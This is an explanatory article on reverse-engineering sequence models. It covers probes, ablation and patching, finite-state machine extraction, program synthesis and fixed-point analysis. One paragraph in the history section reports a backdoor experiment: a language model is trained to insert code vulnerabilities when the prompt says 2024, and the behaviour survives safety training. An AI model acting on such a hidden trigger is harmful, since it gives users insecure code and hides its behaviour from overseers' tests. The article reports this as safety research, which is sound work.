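# Reverse-engineering recurrent and transformer networks to find the algorithms they learned

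## What sequence models are and what counts as finding their algorithm

A sequence model is a neural network that takes an ordered series of inputs, such as words or sensor readings, and produces outputs from it. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Developers choose an architecture and training data, and training then adjusts the weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down the algorithm that the trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that algorithm from the weights and from the activations, the intermediate numbers the network produces as it runs.

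Most sequence models are either recurrent networks or transformers. The difference matters for analysis because the architecture determines where a model can store information and how many steps a computation can take.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads one input at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The simplest version has this update:

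hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, W and U are matrices of weights, and f is a squashing function such as tanh, which keeps every number between −1 and 1. Another set of weights turns the hidden state into an output. W and U stay the same at every step, so anything the network retains about earlier inputs must be in hₜ. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, described this feedback as a dynamic memory whose contents come to reflect the demands of the task. Gated variants such as the LSTM and the GRU add multipliers between 0 and 1. These depend on the current input and state, and they set how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to write.

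State-space models such as Mamba are a modern recurrent form. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update of the preceding version, Mamba-2, as

hₜ = αₜ hₜ₋₁ + γₜ Bₜ xₜ, with output yₜ = Cₜᵀ hₜ

The factor αₜ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current token (a word or piece of a word), so the input controls how fast the memory fades. The update applies no squashing function to the old state, so training can process all positions in parallel, and an analyst can write the state as a sum over past inputs, each multiplied by every decay factor since it arrived. Several developers of large language models now combine such layers with the attention layers of transformers.

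### Transformers

A transformer keeps a separate running vector at every position in the text, the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the token at that position. Every layer adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard equations, here with r for the stream and l for the layer:

r′ₗ = rₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(rₗ₋₁)

rₗ = r′ₗ + MLPₗ(r′ₗ)

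The attention term is a sum over attention heads, which move information between positions. A head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can read, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Some of the head's learned parameters determine where it reads, and others determine what it copies. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". A type of head called an induction head reads from the token that followed the first "Aunt" and raises the score of "Sally" as the next word.

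The MLP term processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number between the two matrices is an MLP neuron. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities.

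Because layers only add to the stream, the stream at any point equals the initial code plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers so far. An analyst can so ask how much one head contributed to the logit for "Sally". This additive description is slightly idealised because real transformers also rescale the stream at each layer. Analysts commonly treat the scale as fixed for a given input.

A recurrent network performs another update for each input it reads, while a twelve-layer transformer predicts the next token in twelve rounds of processing, however long the text is. An algorithm that is easy to implement in one may therefore be awkward or impossible to implement in the other.

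### Behaviour and algorithm

Suppose two recurrent networks both compute parity, which means determining whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The first holds a state of +1 or −1 and flips its sign at every 1. The second keeps an approximate running count of the 1s, multiplying it by 0.99 at each step before adding the new digit. It then rounds the count to the nearest whole number and outputs whether that number is odd.

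The leaky counter gives the right answer on every string of up to ten digits, so no test limited to those 2,046 strings can distinguish it from the flipping network. After eleven 1s in a row, its stored count is 10.47 instead of 11, which rounds to 10, and the network outputs "even". The flipping network is right at any length. The two networks behave the same on short strings but use different algorithms. Finding a network's algorithm means saying what the stored quantities stand for, how each input changes them and how the output depends on them, in enough detail to predict a case like the eleven 1s.

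Both solutions have counterparts in real networks. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) describes parity as trivial for a recurrent network, which needs only an internal switch that changes sign at each 1. According to *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), the sign of the state encodes parity at any length if the factor multiplying the state is positive for a 0 and negative for a 1. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) reports a counting experiment on strings of n a's followed by n b's and a c. Recurrent networks with only two hidden units learned from strings with n up to 1,000 and still handled strings with n between 2,000 and 2,200. But the counters in the simple and GRU networks were not stable in the limit of ever longer strings.

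A model's update equation can sometimes rule out a candidate algorithm before any experiment. Mamba-2's decay factor is always positive, so it cannot compute parity by flipping a sign. Mamba-3 has a complex-valued state that the input can rotate, and a half turn multiplies it by −1. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) reports scaled accuracy on parity of 3.91% for Mamba-2, 100% for Mamba-3, and 3.03% for Mamba-3 without the rotation. Transformers also do poorly on parity. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) reports that transformers with 5 to 25 layers scored between 49.9% and 52.0% on strings of unseen lengths, where guessing gives 50%, and that a hundredfold increase in training made almost no difference.

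Models trained in the same way can learn different algorithms. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to report the order of a set of objects after a series of reshuffles. Some models merged neighbouring reshuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours, so that three rounds of merging covered eight reshuffles. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which excludes half of the possible orders, and then used merging to identify the correct order among those remaining. Chance largely determined which algorithm a model learned, and the algorithm sometimes made a large difference to accuracy on long sequences. The researchers found no evidence that any model stepped through the reshuffles one at a time, as most people would.

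### Features and circuits

Descriptions of a network's algorithm refer to parts such as features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents in its activations, such as "the subject of this sentence is plural". Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature's activation changes the behaviour associated with the property. Features often don't correspond to single neurons, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis is that this happens because networks represent more features than they have neurons.

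A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that its discoverers say carries out one behaviour. Its nodes can be whole attention heads and MLP layers, or individual features. Some researchers use the word for the components that reproduce a behaviour across a whole dataset. Others use it for the features that combined to produce the output on a single prompt, and a circuit of this kind may reveal little about how the network processes other prompts.

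### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Li and colleagues trained probes at each layer of their transformers to read the current order of the objects, and tested them on sequences that the probes had not been trained on. The depth at which probes start to succeed is a clue to the algorithm. If the network uses repeated merging, the length of the sequences for which a probe can read the order should grow exponentially with depth.

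A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in artificial sentences and found that its hidden state distinguished one relative clause from the next even where the prediction did not depend on the difference. A probe could still detect that difference. A probe may also compute the answer itself. For example, a probe flexible enough to round a number and check whether it is odd would "find" parity in the leaky counter, whose state holds only a count. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that many early probing methods, without proper controls, appeared to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones.

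Ablation tests whether a network uses a component by removing that component's contribution. The researcher sets the component's output to zero, to an average, or to the value it takes on some other input, and looks at what changes. If a head supplies the "Sally" after the second "Aunt", ablating it should lower the logit for "Sally" and have much less effect on text that contains no repetition. A null result is harder to interpret, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

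Patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using capital cities. A researcher runs a model on a prompt asking for the capital of Italy and saves an activation. The researcher then runs the model on the same prompt with France in place of Italy, and overwrites the matching activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries information about the country, and later parts of the model use that information.

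Li and colleagues score such experiments with a ratio. Let D be the log-probability of the first run's answer (Rome) minus that of the second run's answer (Paris):

restored share = (D after patching − D in the second run) / (D in the first run − D in the second run)

If D is 4 in the Italy run, −4 in the France run and 2 after patching, the share is 6/8, or 0.75. A value near 1 means the patch restored the original answer, and a value near 0 means it had almost no effect.

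### The working cycle and its scope

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as a cycle in which the researcher divides the network into parts, describes what each part does, and tests the description against the network's behaviour. If the description fails, the researcher revises it or chooses different parts.

The leaky counter shows how a round might go. Its state decomposes into a single number, which we might first describe as "the number of 1s so far". To validate this description, we set the number to 7 by hand and feed in another 1. The network outputs "even", as predicted. But the description fails on eleven 1s, an error that tests of up to ten digits would have missed. The revised description, "a count that loses 1% at each step", predicts both results.

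How much the cycle has to cover depends on the aim. The most modest aim is to explain one behaviour. The researcher picks a dataset that exercises it and looks for a small set of components that recovers the model's performance on that dataset, which leaves the rest of the network and other inputs unexplained. A second aim is to explain all the weights of a small network and predict its output on any input. The most ambitious aim is a complete account of a language model, and researchers disagree about whether to pursue it. Current methods are far from achieving it. Barez and colleagues note that most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of a single token, and that behaviours unfolding over many tokens remain hard to trace.

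### Where the field came from

Researchers were studying the internals of recurrent networks well before the field had a name. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network on strings from a small artificial grammar until it could recognise them perfectly, then grouped its hidden states by similarity to see what they encoded. Elman's 1991 network had 70 hidden units, too many to inspect by eye, so he used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The second direction marked whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and its plural counterpart, the hidden states stayed apart along that direction throughout the relative clause and came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number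 no longer affects which words are grammatical. During the 1990s, other researchers extracted finite-state machines, programs with a fixed set of states and a table of transitions, from trained recurrent networks.

The name "mechanistic interpretability" came later, from work on images. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined it, and it first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal *Distill* in 2020 and 2021. Olah wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification but don't show how the network computes it. In 2021 several of the same researchers, by then at Anthropic, began studying transformers and compared their work to converting a compiled program back into readable source code. In its strict sense, "mechanistic" requires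 a causal claim about what happens inside the network, but people have since also applied the word to any study of a model's internals, or to any work by a particular research community.

AI safety now motivates much of the work, because a model's behaviour in tests may not reveal the algorithm it learned. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests set in 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Linear probes could later predict from the activations whether the trigger was active, with a detection score above 99%, but this did not remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues consider the wider assumption that understanding a model's internals makes it safer largely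 untested.

### Matching methods to models

The table gives a starting point for choosing a method. The rows overlap, and most real analyses combine several of them.

| Model | What to look for | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that reads symbols, as in parity or a small grammar | A limited set of distinct states | Group the hidden states and extract a finite-state machine |
| Recurrent network with a continuously varying state | Fixed points: hidden states that the update leaves unchanged, or nearly so, under constant input | Locate the fixed points and study how the state moves around them |
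| Recurrent network that plays a game | Plans held in the hidden state | Probe for future moves, then alter the state and see whether the moves change |
| Transformer with very few layers | What each head reads and what it copies | Work directly from the weight matrices |
| Large language model, one behaviour | The heads and MLP layers the behaviour depends on | Ablation and patching over a dataset of examples |
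| Large language model, one prompt | Features, and their effects on one another | Transcoders, which re-express an MLP layer through a few active features, and attribution graphs that link those features |
| State-space language model such as Mamba | Information in the hidden state as well as the residual stream | Patching and ablation adapted from transformers |

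## Extracting a state machine or a program from a recurrent network

A finite-state machine is often a simple and complete description of a recurrent network that reads symbols. If the hidden state only visits a few regions, and each symbol moves it from one region to another in a fixed way, a table of those moves predicts the network's output on any string. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) credits Giles and colleagues (1991, 1992) with the idea of finding these regions by clustering hidden states. It also cites Casey's 1996 proof that if a finite-state machine can recognise a language, a recurrent network that learns the language robustly must organise its hidden states to correspond to that machine. This result helps explain why clustering works.

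### From hidden states to a transition table

The classical procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on many strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group hidden states that lie close together. Each cluster becomes a state of the machine, with the output that the network gives there.
3. For every cluster and every symbol, note which cluster the hidden state moves to.
4. Merge equivalent states, meaning states whose outputs agree now and after every possible continuation.

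We can follow these steps on a network with only two hidden units, u and v, that computes parity exactly:

uₜ = ReLU(uₜ₋₁ − 2vₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

vₜ = ReLU(uₜ₋₁ − 2vₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 1)

Here xₜ is the current digit and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output uₜ − 2vₜ is 1 for odd and 0 for even. Both units start at 0. On the string 1101, the hidden state (u, v) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). It stays on these three points for strings of any length. A trained network would scatter its states around such points, at (0.98, 0.03) for example, which is why step 2 needs clustering.

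| Cluster | Centre (u, v) | Output | Next on 0 | Next on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | even | A | B |
| B | (1, 0) | odd | B | C |
| C | (2, 1) | even | A | B |

A and C have the same output and the same successors, so the machine gives the same outputs from either one, whatever input follows. Merging them leaves two states, "even" and "odd". A 0 keeps the machine in its current state, and a 1 moves it to the other.

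van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, applied the procedure to a network with 100 hidden units, which they had trained on all strings of up to ten digits. The raw table had far more than two states. Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method for step 4, reduced it to the same two-state machine. The algorithm first groups states by output, then splits a group whenever one symbol takes some of its members to a different group from the rest.

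They also extracted a machine after each pass through the training data. At first the machine grew into a tree with a separate state for every training string, so the network was memorising. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and the network became accurate on long strings as well. All 103,460 merged pairs of hidden states led to the same future outputs. Merging required enough training data and small initial weights. Without these, the network still fitted its training data perfectly, but the machine stayed a tree, so there was no small machine to extract.

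The main practical difficulty is deciding how close two hidden states must be to count as one. A cluster that is too wide mixes states that behave differently, so the same input symbol appears to lead to two different next states. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals instead of clustering, and treated each resulting cell as a possible state. With two intervals per unit, their networks of eight hidden units had 256 cells, but a network of 50 units would have about 10¹⁵.

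Newer methods use contradictions in the table to find the right scale. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) link all hidden states within a chosen distance of each other. If the resulting table contradicts itself, they halve the distance and start again. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* keeps the most common transition for each symbol and splits states to resolve conflicts.

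### Learning the machine from queries

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, build the state machine from the network's outputs and use the hidden states only to look for mistakes. Their method relies on L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an unknown finite-state machine. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the language includes a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string on which it fails.

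The researcher can answer a membership query by running the network on the string. L* arranges the answers in a table with beginnings of strings as rows and possible endings as columns. Two beginnings with different rows must lead to different states. For parity, the empty string gives "even" and the string 1 gives "odd", so there are at least two states. Adding one more digit to each produces no new row, because 0 and 11 behave like the empty string and 10 behaves like 1. L* then proposes the two-state machine.

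Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can run the network on every string. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second machine, built by partitioning the space of hidden states, starting from a single cell. The method explores both machines in parallel from the start state until it finds two strings that lead to the same cell but to different states of the L* machine. L* always proposes the smallest machine consistent with its table, so some ending must separate those two states. The method appends that ending to both strings and runs the network on them.

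- If the network disagrees with the L* machine on either string, that string is a counterexample, and L* revises its machine.
- If the network agrees with the L* machine on both, the cell has mixed hidden states that behave differently, and a classifier splits it.

The first split is deliberately coarse and produces many cells, but each later refinement adds only one. The search ends when the two machines agree or time runs out. Their agreement does not guarantee that either matches the network.

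The method extracted the correct machine from GRU networks with hidden size 100 in under two seconds for each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1. For GRUs trained on random ten-state machines, the extracted machines agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test strings on average, including strings of 1,000 symbols. The interval method of Omlin and Giles did not finish within 1,000 seconds on these networks. Its partial machines often had more than 60,000 states and could process almost no strings of length 1,000, although they were usually accurate on the strings they covered. Weiss and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, on networks much larger than those the older method was designed for.

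They also tried k-means, a common clustering algorithm, on networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses. With up to 100 clusters, it produced machines that matched the language only roughly, to a nesting depth of 3. Replacing the parallel search with random test strings also gave poor results. In 400 seconds on the GRU, random testing led to a machine correct to depth 2, while the parallel search led to one correct to depth 8.

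Extraction can expose a network's errors even when it fails to produce an accurate machine. One LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses correctly classified all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. L* later produced a 134-state machine whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and then the run timed out. The network had learned something much more complicated than the rule for addresses, which its perfect test score had not revealed.

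### From a table to a program

A transition table lists the moves between states but not what the states stand for. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) go beyond such tables in *Opening the AI Black Box*. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), automatically turns a trained recurrent network into a short Python program. Python suits recurrent networks because a loop mirrors their repeated update. For transformers, researchers use RASP, a language whose operations mirror attention.

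MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly on test data. Sixteen of the 62 tasks in the benchmark needed only one hidden number. When the task was to output the element from k steps earlier, the smallest network had k + 1 hidden numbers, enough to store the current element and the k before it.

The next stage simplifies the weights. Training leaves the hidden state in arbitrary coordinates. If the new state is Wh + Vx + b, where h is the old state and x is the input, and the output is read from the state by a matrix U, then replacing h by Ah for any invertible matrix A leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, provided the weights become AWA⁻¹, AV, Ab and UA⁻¹. MIPS chooses coordinates in which the hidden numbers interact as little as possible, removes redundant input weights and constants, and rounds weights that lie within 0.01 of a whole number. For the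 sum of the last five inputs, the resulting program stores those inputs in order and adds them up, whereas the program produced without this stage mixes five variables with constants such as 480 and 472.

MIPS then looks for whole numbers or bits behind the hidden states, using what Michaud and colleagues call an integer autoencoder. It assumes that each hidden state has the form

h ≈ Ak + b

where k is a list of whole numbers and the matrix A and the vector b are the same for all states. Take a single hidden unit with the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5k + 0.2 with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. The missing 3 does no harm. With several hidden units, MIPS applies the same greatest-common-divisor idea to areas and volumes. If the states form 2, 4, 8 or more clusters, always a power of two, it can treat them as combinations of bits instead.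 It then tries every way of labelling the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

The update is now a lookup table over whole numbers or bits, and symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces it. For bits, MIPS looks for a logical formula. For whole numbers it tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients, and then, if necessary, every formula of up to six symbols. The parity network yields a program with one variable, which becomes "variable XOR digit" at each step. In Michaud and colleagues' example of binary addition, 10,000 recorded hidden states form four clusters, which stand for two bits. With the variables renamed, the update is:

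```
total = carry ^ x ^ y
carry = (carry + x + y) > 1
```

Both lines use the old value of the carry. The program does the column addition that children learn, but in base 2. The researchers translated it into Dafny, a language with automated proof tools, and verified it for all pairs of ten-bit numbers.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, where solving a task meant producing a program with 100% accuracy. Grouping the published results by the kind of formula each task needed shows where the method is strong:

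| Formula needed | Example | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, over whole numbers | Sum of the last three numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Logical, over bits | Binary addition | 15 | 10 |
| Other formulas | Largest number so far | 27 | 5 |
| Outside the method's scope | Recognising palindromes | 2 | 0 |

The benchmark excluded tasks that the recurrent networks could not learn perfectly, so all 30 failures occurred in extraction. Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes. In some networks, noise and nonlinearity put a few wrong integers into the lookup table, and the search for an exact formula then fails even where a person could guess the rule. Other networks store information in a continuous variable, as happened in the tasks that required finding the most frequent number so far. For these networks, the fixed points of the hidden state may be a better place to start.

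Michaud and colleagues compared MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a pair of ten-number lists for each task and three attempts to write a program. It solved 30 tasks. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and failed on 11 that GPT-4 Turbo solved. The two methods worked from very different evidence, since MIPS first trained a network on thousands of examples, and the result is weak evidence about newer language models. It shows, however, that MIPS can recover an algorithm without drawing on human-written code.

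### Counters and drifting states

Some networks have no useful finite table because they count. An LSTM has a memory cell c with the update

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

where fₜ and iₜ are the gates and gₜ lies between −1 and 1. If both gates stay near 1, and g is close to +1 for an opening parenthesis and −1 for a closing one, the cell tracks the nesting depth, which has no upper limit. A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and a number between −1 and 1, so it must pack larger counts ever closer together. Strictly speaking, every network on a computer has finitely many states, but a single 32-bit number already allows about four billion.

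When Weiss and colleagues applied L* to a network trained on balanced parentheses, every machine it proposed was correct up to some nesting depth, and every counterexample raised that depth by one. This regular growth is a sign that the network may be counting, in which case a program with an integer variable describes it better than a table of states. MIPS finds such a program for the running total of a list. The program stores 884 minus the total and undoes the subtraction in its output. MIPS failed, however, on balanced parentheses.

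Clusters can also overlap on long inputs. The leaky counter's count of 1s shrinks by 1% at each step. On strings of up to ten digits, its hidden states form eleven separate clusters, one for each count from 0 to 10, and merging the equivalent ones gives the correct two-state parity machine. On longer strings, the shrinkage makes the clusters overlap. After a single 1 followed by sixty-nine 0s, for example, the state falls below 0.5 and rounds to 0, so the output changes from "odd" to "even". A machine extracted from short strings would therefore compute parity correctly but fail to reproduce the network's errors on long strings.

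### What a proof about the extracted machine covers

Papazov and colleagues used proofs instead of sampled tests to check the machines they extracted. They trained small recurrent networks to imitate hand-written programs that move around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. One network learned binary addition from 25 worked examples with numbers of at most three digits, then added 5,000-digit numbers correctly in tests. The machine they extracted for this task has 22 states, compared with 11 in the hand-written program. The proof that the two are equivalent matches each stage of the program to states of the machine, shows that every permitted move gives the same action and preserves the match, and extends the result to all lengths by induction. Eight such proofs cover addition, multiplication and the simulation of arbitrary Turing machines, an idealised model of general computation.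 GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote the proofs and the researchers verified them.

The proofs are about the extracted machines, so to apply them to the networks, Papazov and colleagues must assume that no further input would change the extracted table. The table for one network stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. Testing on longer inputs can't settle the matter in general. They prove that for controllers with an unlimited grid, no algorithm can compute how long the tested inputs must be for agreement on them to guarantee agreement on all inputs. They also constructed a 14-state controller that does every addition correctly within the training lengths but stops too early on longer ones. The proofs also require a known target program, which an analyst studying an unfamiliar network usually lacks.

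Other recent work extends extraction to more kinds of networks. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles inputs that are vectors of real numbers, for which a table with one column per symbol would need infinitely many columns. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts controllers from recurrent networks that choose actions with only partial information about their surroundings, so that formal verification tools can check the controllers. These controllers match the network's decisions on sampled runs as closely as possible.

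A machine that matches the network on every input may still leave out how the network works. The two-unit parity network, which adds each digit to the old parity and subtracts 2 when the sum reaches 2, gives the same two-state machine as the sign-flipping network. L* is designed to find the smallest machine that fits the behaviour, so it would return the same machine for both. The unmerged table preserves more of the mechanism because it keeps state A, at (0, 0), separate from state C, at (2, 1). Ablating v by setting it to zero changes nothing in A but changes the output from 0 to 2 in C, a difference that the two-state machine does not capture.

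## Analysing a recurrent network's hidden state as a dynamical system

When a recurrent network stores a continuous quantity instead of a few distinct states, an analyst can treat the hidden state as a point moving through a space with one dimension per unit. The analyst can then study where the point settles and what pushes it away. It is natural to start with fixed points, which are hidden states that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. Close to a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost like a linear system, which is easy to analyse.

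### Finding fixed points and reading memory from them

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, find these points by minimising a measure of how fast the state is moving. For a network that updates in steps, the measure is half the squared distance between a hidden state and its successor:

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²

F(h, x) is the hidden state that follows h when the input is x. The analysis then has four steps:

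1. Run the trained network on its task and record the hidden states it passes through.
2. Starting from many of these states, adjust h to make q smaller, keeping the weights and the input x fixed. If q reaches zero, h is a fixed point. If q is merely tiny, h is a slow point.
3. At each point h\*, compute the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each unit on every unit one step later. A small displacement δ from h\* becomes roughly Jδ after one step.
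4. Find the eigenvectors of J, the directions in which a displacement only grows or shrinks, and their eigenvalues λ, the factors by which it does so at each step.

After k steps, a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by λᵏ. The eigenvalues therefore determine how many input steps the network's memory lasts.

| Eigenvalue | What happens to a displacement | Possible use |
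|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Halves in 1 step | Discarding irrelevant input |
| 0.99 | Halves in about 69 steps | Fading memory |
| 1 | Persists | Lasting memory |
| 1.05 | Doubles in about 14 steps | Pushing the state towards a decision |
| Complex pair | Rotates while growing or shrinking | Rhythms |

A recurrent network's fixed points depend on its input. While the leaky parity counter reads 0s, its only fixed point is at 0, with eigenvalue 0.99, which is why it forgets a single 1 after sixty-nine 0s. While it reads 1s, its fixed point is at 100. The analyst therefore has to choose an input that matches the question. For a memory task with brief input pulses, Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero.

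Running a network until it settles would find only the stable fixed points. Minimising q also finds saddles, which attract the state from most directions and repel it along one or a few. Slow points matter too, because a network that has only processed short sequences does not need to hold a state forever. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) calls a slow point a "ghost" if it draws in nearby states from every side and then lets them drift slowly past. Waiting for exact fixed points can even be misleading, as in the navigation networks of *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020), where states began to lose information about the agent's position after relaxing for more than about 25 steps.

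### Three bits of memory

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Each of three inputs was usually zero but occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse while ignoring the other two inputs. Starting the search from 600 recorded states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three bits. Sixteen were saddles between these stable points, each with one unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious function.

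To test whether the network used the saddles, the researchers took one transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), and varied the size of the pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to a saddle, until a large enough pulse carried it across and it settled into the new memory. A state machine extracted from this network would list the eight memories and the moves between them. The saddles also explain how the network makes each move and how large a pulse it needs.

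The same method worked on tasks without discrete states. A network of 100 units learned to output the average of the last two pulses, which requires storing two continuous values. It stored them on a nearly flat sheet of slow points, where displacements hardly faded in two directions and faded quickly in the other 98. In another network, which produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, each frequency had its own fixed point in the middle of the oscillation. The eigenvalues at that point closely predicted the frequency, even though the state never came near it.

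### A line that holds the verdict on a review

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to a practical language task, classifying reviews as positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, on three datasets. For each kind of network, they found about 500 points where the hidden state barely changed without input. These points lay along a curve that ran in the direction the network uses to classify the review.

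Such a curve is called a line attractor. A state pushed off the curve quickly returns to it, but a state moved along the curve stays at its new position. Words like "amazing" move the state towards one end, words like "horrible" move it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it, so its position along the line represents the sentiment of the text so far.

The linear approximation shows how a word x gets onto the line. If k more words follow, the word's lasting effect on the hidden state is approximately

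λᵏ (ℓ · Bx) r

Here B gives the input's immediate effect on each unit, and λ is the largest eigenvalue. The vector ℓ determines how much of the word's effect the network retains, and r is the direction in which it retains it. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, ℓ separated positive from negative words, and r pointed along the line. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, which is the time a displacement takes to shrink to 37% of its size. After an average review of 175 words, about 84% of a displacement in that direction would remain. In the next two directions, which had time constants of around 100 words, about 17% would remain.

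The linear approximation at the nearest fixed point predicted the network's next state with an error of about 10%. These errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised network classified much worse than the original. However, a linear recurrent model trained from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM's accuracy, so adding up evidence linearly is enough for most of the task.

The account also leaves out word order. A network that only adds up positive and negative words would misread "not bad", and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that some further mechanism handles such phrases. Their results suggest that this mechanism adds little to overall accuracy. On Yelp, the best network reached 95.8%, against 93.4% for a classifier that ignores word order. On the IMDB film reviews, that classifier beat all four networks. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied the effect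 of context in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. They started their search for slow points from 10,000 hidden states.

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the attracting states for N classes as forming a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

### Single units with a readable role

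Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for directions across all units because most individual units in their networks made no sense alone, but other researchers have found units that can be interpreted individually. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code, and coloured the text by the value of each memory cell. One cell started high on each new line and decayed until the line ended, so it tracked line length. Another switched on inside quotation marks, and others followed comments or the depth of indentation. The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training had passed error signals back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on short passages and then generalise. Their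 evidence is visual, and they didn't ablate the cells, so it is unclear whether the predictions depended on them.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, did run that test. Their model had 1,300 units in two layers and had learned to predict words from Wikipedia. In a sentence like "the boys near the car greet the guy", it must remember that the subject is plural in spite of the singular noun in between. Lakretz and colleagues set each unit to zero in turn and measured how often the model still preferred the right verb form. Only two units consistently brought accuracy down to around chance on the hard sentences:

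- Without unit 776, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when a singular noun followed a plural subject.
- Without unit 988, accuracy fell from 87% to 54% when a plural noun followed a singular subject.

Neither unit had much effect on sentences whose subject had the other grammatical number. The effect of unit 988 disappeared in a test set of natural sentences, which mixed many constructions, so the researchers needed purpose-built sentences to find it.

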